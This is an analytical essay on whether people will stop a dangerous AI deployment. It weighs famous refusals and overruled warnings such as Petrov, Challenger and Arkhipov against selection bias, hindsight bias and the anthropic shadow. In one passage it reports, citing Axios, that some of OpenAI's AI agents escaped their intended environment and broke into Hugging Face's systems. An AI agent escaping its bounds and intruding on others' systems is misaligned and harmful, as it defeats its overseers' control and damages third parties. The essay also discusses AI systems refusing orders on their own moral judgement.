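# Overruled warnings and celebrated refusals: what past dissenters suggest about whether someone will stop a dangerous AI deployment

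## Celebrated refusals, overruled warnings and the inference to AI

Somebody saw the danger before many disasters, and also in many cases where no disaster followed. Historians, psychologists and safety engineers study whether that person objected, who listened, and whether the objection stopped anything. People who worry about artificial intelligence ask the same questions because they expect that a company or government will one day be about to deploy a dangerous AI system, either by releasing it to users or by putting it in charge of something important.

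Two well-known cases suggest opposite answers to whether someone will stop a dangerous AI deployment. In one, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, and people remember him as the man who saved the world.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning, but they were overruled. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

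### The inference

The inference from stories like Petrov's to AI is roughly that when somebody is about to deploy a dangerous AI system dangerously, somebody else will probably refuse, and the deployment will not happen. It rests on the premises that people at the controls have refused before, some of them against orders and with a great deal to lose, and that dangerous AI systems will have people at the controls too. For the deployment to be stopped this way, someone has to notice the danger, object and prevail, and the halt then has to hold.

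A single case like Petrov's proves that a person *can* refuse, which nobody seriously doubts. Relying on someone to refuse requires knowing that someone probably will. That depends on how often people refuse when a refusal is needed, a rate that can't be estimated from a handful of stories.

Few people write the argument out in full, but its parts appear separately. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the conclusion without any historical support when he told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) gives the history. It argues that some of the biggest catastrophes never happened because people on the ground disobeyed, and its examples are the East German border guards of 1989 and, as perhaps the best one, Petrov. Patel applies these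 examples to AI systems, which he expects to do most of the work of soldiers and officials within twenty years. He wants those systems to have a moral sense robust enough that they could refuse as well. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War*, one of Amodei's reasons for keeping people in the loop is the hope that a person would refuse or report an illegal order.

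*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Stefan Schubert, 2016) argued, without relying on individual heroes, that forecasters of disaster extend a trend and forget that other people will act to change it. Its examples range from Marx's prediction of revolution to the Y2K computer bug. Schubert called this error sleepwalk bias, but added that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. He thought this was more likely when the catastrophe arrives too fast, when it is hard to observe (artificial general intelligence was his tentative example), when more immediate concerns crowd it out, when the parties are in conflict or each waits for the others to bear the burden, and when the problem is technically harder than it looked. One commenter replied with a list of occasions when someone could surely have been expected to act but no one did enough: the diplomats of 1914,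 Hitler's generals before the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the owners of the Titanic when they decided how many lifeboats to carry.

Other writers draw the opposite lesson from history. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an international body that would research AI and back off if the work looked dangerous. Its staff would have to reject thousands of proposals over decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary officials would keep doing so. They cite the crew at Chernobyl, who by their account continued their test because it had already been aborted three times.

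### Petrov Day and other places where people tell the stories

Yudkowsky also started Petrov Day with his post *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), which appeared on what is now LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He asks readers to take a minute, wherever they are, to not destroy the world; Lizka (2022) reposted the text in full. In a comment on the original post, Carl Shulman proposed a prize for averting mega-disasters, with Petrov as the first winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea and suspected that people give too little attention to anyone who saves millions by *not* pressing a button.

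Such a prize has existed since 2017, when the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit that supports AI safety research, gave its first Future of Life Award and $50,000 to the family of Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer credited with blocking the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Petrov's award followed (Future of Life Institute, 2018). In the 2017 award notice, the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn said that this century will probably bring technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and so "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". But needing such people does not mean we can expect them to appear.

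*Petrov Day Retrospective* (Ruby, 2021) traces Petrov Day from Yudkowsky's post to a ceremony that Jim Babcock wrote in 2014 for small gatherings, to which someone later added a red button that would end the party for everybody. In 2019 the LessWrong team moved the button to the website and gave certain users codes that could take down the front page for a day. Nobody used a code that year, but somebody did in 2020. In 2021 the organisers gave codes to 200 people, half of them from the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site that was also at stake, and both sites stayed up. Ruby's reason for taking the event seriously is that members of the community may soon face choices like Petrov's, which is almost word for word the second premise of the inference. AI comes first on Ruby's list of places where that might happen. LessWrong's *Petrov Day* page records some form of the event every year from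 2019 to 2024, and posts on the subject continue into September 2026.

It is less clear what Petrov Day celebrates. In 2023 the organisers asked users to choose the day's most important virtue. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) lists the options: avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilisation more likely, reporting accurately what one believes, orienting quickly to a new situation, and resisting social pressure. These virtues can conflict, and critics of the button said that it had made them conflict. Petrov was under pressure to raise the alarm, whereas all the pressure on LessWrong users was against pressing the button. One commenter under Ruby's retrospective observed that the game shows people conforming. Another pointed out that Petrov could have passed the alert to his superiors, perhaps adding his own doubts, without being blamed, but that he would then be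 unknown today.

Petrov's story is also told outside this circle. Vatican News (2024) proposed it as a paradigm for any discussion of AI in war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, tells it as *The Man Who Saved the World* in its collection "Heroes and Hiccups". *Petrov Day* (2014), one of the more sober tellings, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, warns that the episode is easy to romanticise. Petrov could equally be described as an engineer who knew the limits of his equipment and did his job properly, and many other close calls passed without any named person to thank.

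### Terms

That last remark is a reason to distinguish the event from the person. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, for whatever reason. It may involve a brave act, a lucky malfunction, or nothing anyone noticed at the time.

A *refusal* means declining to take or approve a step that one's role calls for. The role matters because, as another of Ruby's commenters put it, merely not starting a nuclear war is something Petrov shares with Stalin, Mao and every other leader of a nuclear power. Petrov differs from them because his post called for something else. But accounts disagree about what he did. Patel says he refused to alert his superiors, while Yudkowsky, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Practical Ethics all say he reported a false alarm, which is closer to giving a professional judgement that others then accepted.

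*Dissent* means warning decision-makers that a planned step is dangerous without having the power to block it, as the Thiokol engineers did. A *veto* is a formal power to stop a step by withholding consent. The Future of Life Institute credits Arkhipov with having one.

A warning can be *overruled*, meaning that someone with authority heard it and went ahead anyway, or *unheard*, meaning that it never reached the person who decided or never got an answer. A better reporting channel may rescue an unheard warning but do nothing for one that the boss has already read and rejected.

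### Why consent differs from advice

Suppose three officers must all agree before a launch, and each of them, independently, has a one-in-five chance of refusing. (The numbers are invented.) The launch goes ahead only if all three consent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The chance of a stop is therefore about 49%, although each officer alone is very likely to comply. If the same three people, with the same judgement and nerve, could only advise a commander who gives way to an objection three times in ten, somebody would still object 49% of the time. But the chance of a stop would fall to 0.488 × 0.3, or about 15%.

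In the second case, an objection succeeds only if the commander is also willing to yield, even though everyone is just as brave. Treating the officers as independent is also optimistic, because people in one control room share the same instruments and the same fear, and they watch each other. The default outcome changes too. If a step requires someone's consent, that person can delay it by stalling when unsure, but if they can only advise, it goes ahead unless they persuade someone to stop it, usually against a deadline.

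So a story about a veto is weak evidence about advisers, and the first question about any refusal is whether the step could have gone ahead without the person who refused. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that people may be unable to control. His resignation was a kind of refusal, but a resignation does not by itself oblige an employer to stop.

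A veto also binds only the organisation that recognises it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which reported Coxon's departure, describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow down alone and who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that week that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Even so, Axios reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused parts of its development of frontier models, its most advanced systems, after some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

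### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning that reaches someone with authority has four possible outcomes, because that person can heed or overrule it and the danger can be real or not.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Heeded** | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (warning 1974, treaty 1987) | The language model GPT-2 (held back in 2019) |
| **Overruled** | The Challenger launch (1986) | The Large Hadron Collider (switched on in 2008) |

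Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase the gases out only thirteen years later, after scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, an early text generator, to mass-produce fake news. It withheld the full version for about nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of the collider warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicists went ahead, pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.

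Refusal stories belong in the top left cell, if a refusal counts as a warning that was heeded, and engineers' stories about Challenger belong directly below. Both kinds of story leave the right-hand column, which holds the false alarms, nearly empty, because a false alarm has no victims and no rescuer. But the person who receives a warning cannot tell at the time which column it belongs in. Faced with a worried subordinate and a schedule, they can only choose the row, by heeding the warning or overruling it.

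Sorting cases into columns afterwards is harder than the table suggests. When people heed a warning and no disaster follows, it may be because they acted or because the warning was mistaken. Schubert counts Y2K among the catastrophes that could have happened had people not acted. A commenter on his post responded to a similar list of averted disasters by asking how many of them would have happened anyway. The bottom row is also hard to sort, because gambles at bad odds often succeed, so a safe outcome does not prove that the objectors were wrong.

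The table has no cell for warnings that went unheard or for people who noticed the danger and kept quiet. It omits Chernobyl because the evidence that operators there objected and were overruled is poor, although many people would group it with Challenger on that basis.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether someone will stop a dangerous deployment, but none answers the question alone. Selection theory describes how an estimate is affected when cases are collected because of how they ended. It can expose a bad estimate but does not supply a good one. Case reports, the best of which rest on sworn testimony and documents from the time, show how a warning was passed on and who had the power to act on it, though a well-documented case may be very unusual. Experimenters can count everyone, including all those who went along, and can vary one condition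 at a time, but they must use small stakes and willing participants. Surveys and accident records come from real workplaces with real hierarchies, but surveys depend on people admitting to their own silence, and accident records usually begin only after an accident. Reports from inside AI companies are the most directly relevant evidence. They are also the thinnest, because they come largely from the companies themselves or from people who have left, and because nobody yet knows how to classify most of the warnings.

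## How the choice of cases distorts the estimate

The four conditions for a stop come in sequence, so the chance of a stop is a product:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(object, given notice) × P(prevail, given objection) × P(halt holds, given that it prevailed)

Each factor after the first covers only the cases that passed the previous step. P(object, given notice), for example, is the share of people who speak up among those who have seen the danger. Because the factors multiply, a stop can be unlikely even when each step usually works. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, the chance of a stop is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

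In a collection of successful refusals, all four factors equal 1, because a case is included only if someone noticed the problem, objected and prevailed, and nobody reversed the halt. Adding a hundred more cases like Petrov's would leave every factor at 1. Estimating the real values requires counting the people who failed at each step as well. Experimenters and survey researchers have done this for some of these steps and found values well below 1.

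The last factor is the easiest to forget because stories tend to end at the moment of success. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example from economics. Albert Hirschman had argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as competing groups learned that their competition was futile. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. The two years of low inflation appeared to be the work of one conservative president. Accounts of halted AI deployments can mislead in the same way. An account of GPT-2 that ended in the spring of 2019 would have shown a model successfully withheld.

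### Selection by outcome

*Selection by outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended and then using them to estimate how such cases end. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable (the outcome they want to explain). Geddes writes that graduate students all learn not to do this, but that few remember why.

Suppose, she argues, that countries A and B grew quickly and share some feature X. Someone who studies only A and B has half the information needed to judge whether X leads to growth, because countries C to G may also have X and have stagnated.

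Geddes tried this on a real argument. Scholars of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had noticed that all five economies grew fast while their governments kept unions weak, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions, legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but scholars trying to explain fast growth had left them out. Geddes adds that a test with two variables can't prove the original idea false.

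Another of Geddes's tests is closer to the refusal stories. Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. Geddes took Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol thought necessary, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that involved invasion or loss of territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution, two revolutions with no such defeat, and one case, Bolivia, where a revolution followed a defeat. In this rough test, one defeat in eight was followed by a revolution, although someone who looked only at the three famous revolutions would have found foreign pressure every time.

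It is easy to make the same reversal with refusal stories. They may show that when somebody narrowly averts a disaster, a brave person is often involved. The inference to AI requires the converse, that when a brave person is involved, somebody usually averts the disaster. A brave person could be involved in nearly every narrow escape even if brave people hardly ever avert disasters.

The stories are still useful. Geddes says that case studies chosen this way are good for working out in detail how something happens, and for suggesting causes that a better sample could test. She also points out the opposite mistake. A careless statistician who looked only at the five fast growers would find no relationship between repression and growth, and might conclude that repression makes no difference. The five cases contain too little information to support either conclusion. A collection of refusal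 stories likewise can't show that refusals are rare or useless.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observe that arguments about selection bias sometimes stall because people disagree about what the dependent variable is. Here it could be whether the objection stopped the step or whether the danger was real. The Petrov and Challenger cases differ on the first. If a false missile alarm counts as a real danger of war, the danger was real in both cases, so a sample of the two still cannot show how often worried people are right.

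### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 1,000 decisions, in all sorts of organisations, would end in disaster if nobody stopped them. Someone notices the danger in 600 cases, and someone objects in 300 of those. Of the objections, 75 prevail, and 60 of the resulting halts hold. The four factors are 0.6, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, and their product is 0.06. The other 240 objectors are overruled, 225 of them at once and 15 after a halt that somebody later lifts.

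Now suppose that the public learns of half of the stops but only one in twenty of the overruled objections. People like to tell of rescues, but most disasters are too small to attract an inquiry, and the people who ignored the warning don't want to publicise it.

| | What happened | What becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Someone objected and stopped it for good | 60 | 30 |
| Someone objected and was overruled | 240 | 12 |
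| Nobody objected | 700 | 0 |

In the example, objecting works 20% of the time (60 in 300). The public hears of only 42 objections, 30 of them successful, and concludes that objecting works 71% of the time, even though nobody has lied or exaggerated. Someone who doesn't know whether anyone will object should expect a stop in only 6% of cases.

There is a shortcut for seeing how much damage the reporting does:

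apparent odds of success = true odds × (share of stops that become known ÷ share of overruled objections that become known)

The true odds of a stop here are 60 to 240, or 1 to 4. Stops are ten times as likely as failures to become known (one half against one twentieth), so the apparent odds are 10 to 4, which is 71%. With real cases, nobody knows how much more likely stops are to become known, so we can't determine from the stories alone whether objections usually work or usually fail without becoming known.

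The example so far includes only dangerous decisions. Suppose the same organisations also make 9,000 safe decisions, and people object to 450 of them. That is only 5%, compared with 30% of the dangerous decisions, so the objectors are fairly discerning. But because safe decisions are nine times as common, only 300 of the 750 objections (40%) concern a real danger.

A manager has good reason to listen to objectors even though most of them are mistaken. An objection raises the estimated chance of disaster from 10% to 40%, which is far too high for a step that might kill people. The lack of an objection is little reassurance, because 700 of the 9,250 decisions that nobody opposes, or 7.6%, end in disaster.

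The success stories also include cases in which objectors stopped a safe decision. If objectors prevail against safe decisions as often as against dangerous ones, they will permanently stop 90 safe decisions and 60 dangerous ones. All 150 cases look the same from outside, and some of the people who stopped safe decisions will sincerely believe that they prevented a disaster.

### Adding the famous dissenters

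Adding the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch to a sample that includes Petrov reduces the distortion less than one might hope, because both cases are selected by their outcomes. People know about the engineers because the shuttle broke apart. Had it landed safely, their objection would probably survive only as an anecdote among rocket engineers, if at all.

In the worked example, suppose journalists find all 240 overruled objectors but still know of only half the stops. The apparent success rate falls from 71% to 11% (30 in 270), which is too low. If they find half of each, the rate happens to be the correct 20%, but they would have no way of knowing that they should stop looking there. The collection still omits the 700 disasters with no objector. It also omits all 450 false alarms, so every dissenter in it was right.

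After a disaster, investigators also search the files for a warning. A large project produces many memos, jokes and half-serious worries. Suppose that in 210 of the 700 disasters to which nobody objected, investigators find a remark that now reads like a warning. They will report that somebody gave warning before 450 of the 940 disasters (48%), when the true figure is 240 (about 26%). Objectors then appear more common than they are, and also less effective, since none of these extra "warnings" stopped anything. Nobody searches the files of the successful projects, which contain the same kinds of remark.

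### Hindsight and outcome bias

Investigators can do this without being dishonest. *Hindsight bias* is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students descriptions, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence stating that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

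Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with four different events, giving 24 comparisons between people who had been told an outcome and people who had not. In all 24, being told an outcome raised the probability that people assigned to it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. English-speaking students who knew no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory. Those who had read that the British won put the chance at 57%, based on the information in the passage. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand, which makes it a particular problem for studies of rare disasters.

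Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. In the passage, one sentence was about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. In one set of students, those who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A worrying memo likewise looks more relevant after a disaster.

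In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known without being told the outcome. A commission of inquiry judging a manager is in roughly the same position as the people in the third experiment.

The original study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to replicate it, two of which failed. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. A failed attempt from 2025 concluded that the original has low replicability. Other researchers have found hindsight bias with many other materials, so the idea is still worth keeping, but the 10.8 points should not be treated as a fixed size for the effect.

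People with outcome bias may know how likely a disaster was and still think worse of the decision because it turned out badly, whereas people with hindsight bias misjudge the probability itself. To separate the two, Baron and Hershey told people the odds in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and a bypass operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The man lives in one version and dies in the other, and readers rate the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

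The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The experiment had only 20 participants, all students, who each rated 15 such cases. Across the matched pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and they rated the rest equally. Many recalled their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect. People said no when Baron and Hershey asked them whether outcomes should count in such judgements. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the effect again.

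Judging decisions by their results is sometimes sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. They say this is also why people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. But that skews the record toward decisions that ended badly. In the worked example, a manager who knows only that someone has objected accepts a 40% chance of disaster by overruling the objection. The same decision ends well six times in ten, and then there is no inquiry.

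The management scholar Jerker Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call a decision "visionary" if it ends well and reckless if it ends badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. Objectors are judged the same way. Defying a superior is seen as courage if the objector turns out to be right, but leads to a disciplinary record if the alarm was false.

### Survivors and small samples

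Denrell's own research is about firms. The firms we can observe today are the ones that survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), he shows that this undersampling of failure can produce false beliefs about good management, and in particular can make risky practices look better than they are.

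A made-up example shows why. Suppose that bold firms have an even chance of earning 20% a year or going bankrupt, while cautious firms all earn 5%. An observer who looks only at the firms still in business will miss the bold ones that went bankrupt, find that the rest earn four times as much as the cautious firms, and recommend boldness.

If this carries over to dissent, the stories probably mislead about methods as well as rates. Open defiance is risky. It sometimes works spectacularly, but when it fails, it may end a career without changing the decision, and few people hear of it. Quiet methods, such as asking for another test or delaying a signature, make poor stories even when they succeed. A reader of famous refusals could conclude that defiance is the most effective way to stop something, but the stories would look the same whether or not that was true.

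There have been only a few occasions when one person may have kept a false alarm from leading to nuclear war, and nobody can draw a random sample from them. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) discuss this problem for organisations, which have to learn from events that rarely happen. One way is to examine many aspects of each event from several points of view. Another is to study what nearly happened or could have happened. They think both methods offer some insight, but warn that neither guarantees valid knowledge or agreement on what the events mean.

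People can interpret the same near miss as evidence that the system almost failed or that its safeguards worked. Airline safety researchers, whose work Georgetown University reported, worry that organisations tend towards the second interpretation. They say near misses "may masquerade as success", and that success leads decision-makers to settle into their routines and stop looking for improvements. Every celebrated refusal is also a near miss. The story can make people feel safer because someone like Petrov was there, but it equally shows that the system had come to depend on him.

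A list of warnings about technologies that turned out to be safe would have the opposite fault. Every warning on it would be mistaken, like the prediction that trains would suffocate their passengers, so the list would be as poor a guide to the next warning as the case of the Challenger engineers.

### When failure leaves no observers

In the examples so far, the failures are hidden, but a diligent researcher could find some of them. Geddes mentions a worse case, in which the failures no longer exist and even a complete sample is biased. Suppose that states which failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century were conquered and absorbed by their neighbours. A researcher who surveyed every eighteenth-century state would find that they all had the innovation, and could learn nothing about whether it had mattered.

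The extreme version is a failure that removes the researchers. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose that a certain catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period and that, if it happened, it had a probability Q of killing everyone. There are observers today in two cases: it didn't happen (probability 1 − P), or it happened and people survived (probability P × (1 − Q)). Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is therefore

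P × (1 − Q) ÷ (1 − P × Q)

If P is 10% and Q is 90%, this comes to about 1.1%. The risk was one in ten, but observers would find such a catastrophe in their own past only about one time in ninety. As Q approaches 1, the share falls to zero, whatever P was. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of the past where the worst events can't appear because nobody would be there to see them. Ćirković and his colleagues were thinking mainly of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the reasoning also applies to refusals. If an unsuccessful refusal would have meant human extinction, no failures become known, and the apparent success rate is 100% even if the true one was tiny.

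*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) argues that our survival is evidence that past risk was low, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low than if it was high. This is the main objection to the view that survival is no evidence of how dangerous the past was. The argument holds even though we could not have observed the outcome in which we died. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad is the usual illustration. Fifty marksmen all fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He would be right to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have found himself dead.

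When Q is 1, the disagreement is about whether to take the existence of observers as given before looking at the record. If one does, a clean record was certain on every hypothesis and can't favour any of them. If one instead counts survival as something learned, its probability was 1 − P, which favours a low P. The second approach seems better for a single planet with a single history, since the people on it know that they survived. Philosophers still dispute how to handle such evidence in general. But even on the objector's view, the lack of extinctions in the record is only one observation and doesn't establish a success rate of 100%.

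The anthropic shadow is probably faint for the nuclear cases, because a nuclear war in the 1960s or 1980s would almost certainly have left survivors. Most worlds in which a Soviet officer made the wrong choice would still have historians to record it. Suppose the war would have killed a quarter of humanity, so that Q, the chance that any given observer is missing, is 0.25. A true risk of 50% would then look like 43%.

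The absence of an accidental nuclear war is evidence about how dangerous the close calls were. Twenty close calls, each with a one-in-five chance of ending in war, would all end peacefully only about 1% of the time, so the typical close call was probably less dangerous than that. But the absence of war doesn't show whether a close call ended peacefully because an officer refused, because a superior would have checked, or because the weapon would not have been fired anyway. Only the details of individual incidents can show how much depended on the person who refused.

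## Refusals credited with preventing nuclear war

Petrov and Arkhipov are the two people most often said to have prevented a nuclear war. Both stories are based on real events, but the popular versions exaggerate each man's power and leave out most of the other people involved.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Union used satellites to watch for American missile launches. Most of what we know about his night comes from interviews he gave to the journalist David Hoffman, including one in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999).

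The alarm began with a single launch, and the system eventually showed five Minuteman intercontinental missiles on their way from the United States. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). But the operators could also see the image from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and another officer was shouting at him to stay calm. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he decided it was false and told his superiors so.

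He gave Hoffman several reasons. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He knew that the satellite system had been rushed into service and was still "raw". The ground radars showed nothing, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radars can't detect missiles below the horizon and would have picked up real ones some minutes after the satellites did. He also admitted that the decision was partly a guess.

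Petrov gave a different kind of reason in a remark quoted in WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017): "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." That motive is admirable, but it is unrelated to whether the missiles were real. An officer with no other reason would dismiss a genuine attack too, and dismissing a real alarm can also be disastrous.

The most likely cause of the alarm was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, found that the satellite on watch, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at the time. High clouds over the missile field could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and as different clouds caught the light, the system counted one launch after another. Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Then investigators asked why he had kept no written record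 during the alarm, and he answered that he didn't have a third hand. In the end they neither punished nor rewarded him.

Accounts differ most on what Petrov told his superiors. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, and Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". But Hoffman writes that the launch reports came so quickly that an alert went to the General Staff automatically, before Petrov could judge whether it was genuine. Podvig also concludes that the alarm went up the whole chain automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it. So Petrov had no alert to withhold, and Patel is wrong that he refused to alert his superiors. Petrov told them that the computer had made a mistake.

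### What would have happened without him

Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project and helped Hoffman with some material for his book on the arms race, doubts that Petrov averted a war. His first reason is that the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov, and only the General Staff's could begin the procedure for a nuclear response.

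That procedure was slow by design. According to Podvig, the duty officer at the General Staff would have set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would have issued a "preliminary command", without which the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. They would then have waited to decide whether to launch until the attack was confirmed, normally by nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

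The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. It had no radars close to the United States, so it could not get enough warning to launch safely before the first missiles landed. It had also built its forces so that enough missiles would survive an attack for it to retaliate. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but this plan also relied on detecting explosions first.

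The higher levels had caught false alarms before. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode without telling anyone while showing his equipment to a visiting Communist Party official. A simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land, and nobody had started the procedure for retaliation.

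The evidence for this argument is limited. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent", so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He finds no sign that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but if it had, the records might well still be secret. His view has also shifted. In 2000 he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who could have authorised a launch. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project he was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he thought this only likely.

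Petrov's superiors would not have judged the warning independently of him, either, because if he had confirmed the attack, they would have had one more reason to believe it. But the ground radars would have given them a separate check a few minutes later, and the rule about waiting for explosions did not depend on anyone at Serpukhov-15. Podvig is probably right that a war was very unlikely.

He nevertheless writes that Petrov "fully deserves the praise". The designers of the satellite system were particularly proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, so it took courage to insist the computer was wrong. Petrov also could not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm or kept quiet.

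These two judgements are compatible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of the three levels above Petrov would have believed a confirmed alarm half the time, and that the leaders would then have launched without waiting for explosions one time in a hundred:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00125

That is one chance in 800. If the war would have killed 200 million people, Petrov's decision saved 250,000 lives in expectation. There was also a 99.9% chance that the war would not have happened even if he had decided otherwise.

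Petrov could report and advise, but he could not order or block a launch. He also did not have to talk a superior out of firing, because none was determined to do so. His case is good evidence that a person can notice an error under pressure and speak up, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a superior wants to go ahead.

His judgement might have mattered more in the United States, which Podvig says was prepared to launch on warning alone, unlike the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once heard that 2,200 Soviet missiles were in the air. He was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has also mentioned launching on reliable warning data,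 so Podvig's reassurance about 1983 may not apply to the next false alarm.

### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, US ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

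The practice charges were meant as a harmless signal. The State Department had described it to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents. A lieutenant on an American destroyer recalled that his crew resented being limited to practice charges and put hand grenades inside toilet-roll tubes. The cardboard held the pins in place until it fell apart in the water, so the grenades went off next to the hull.

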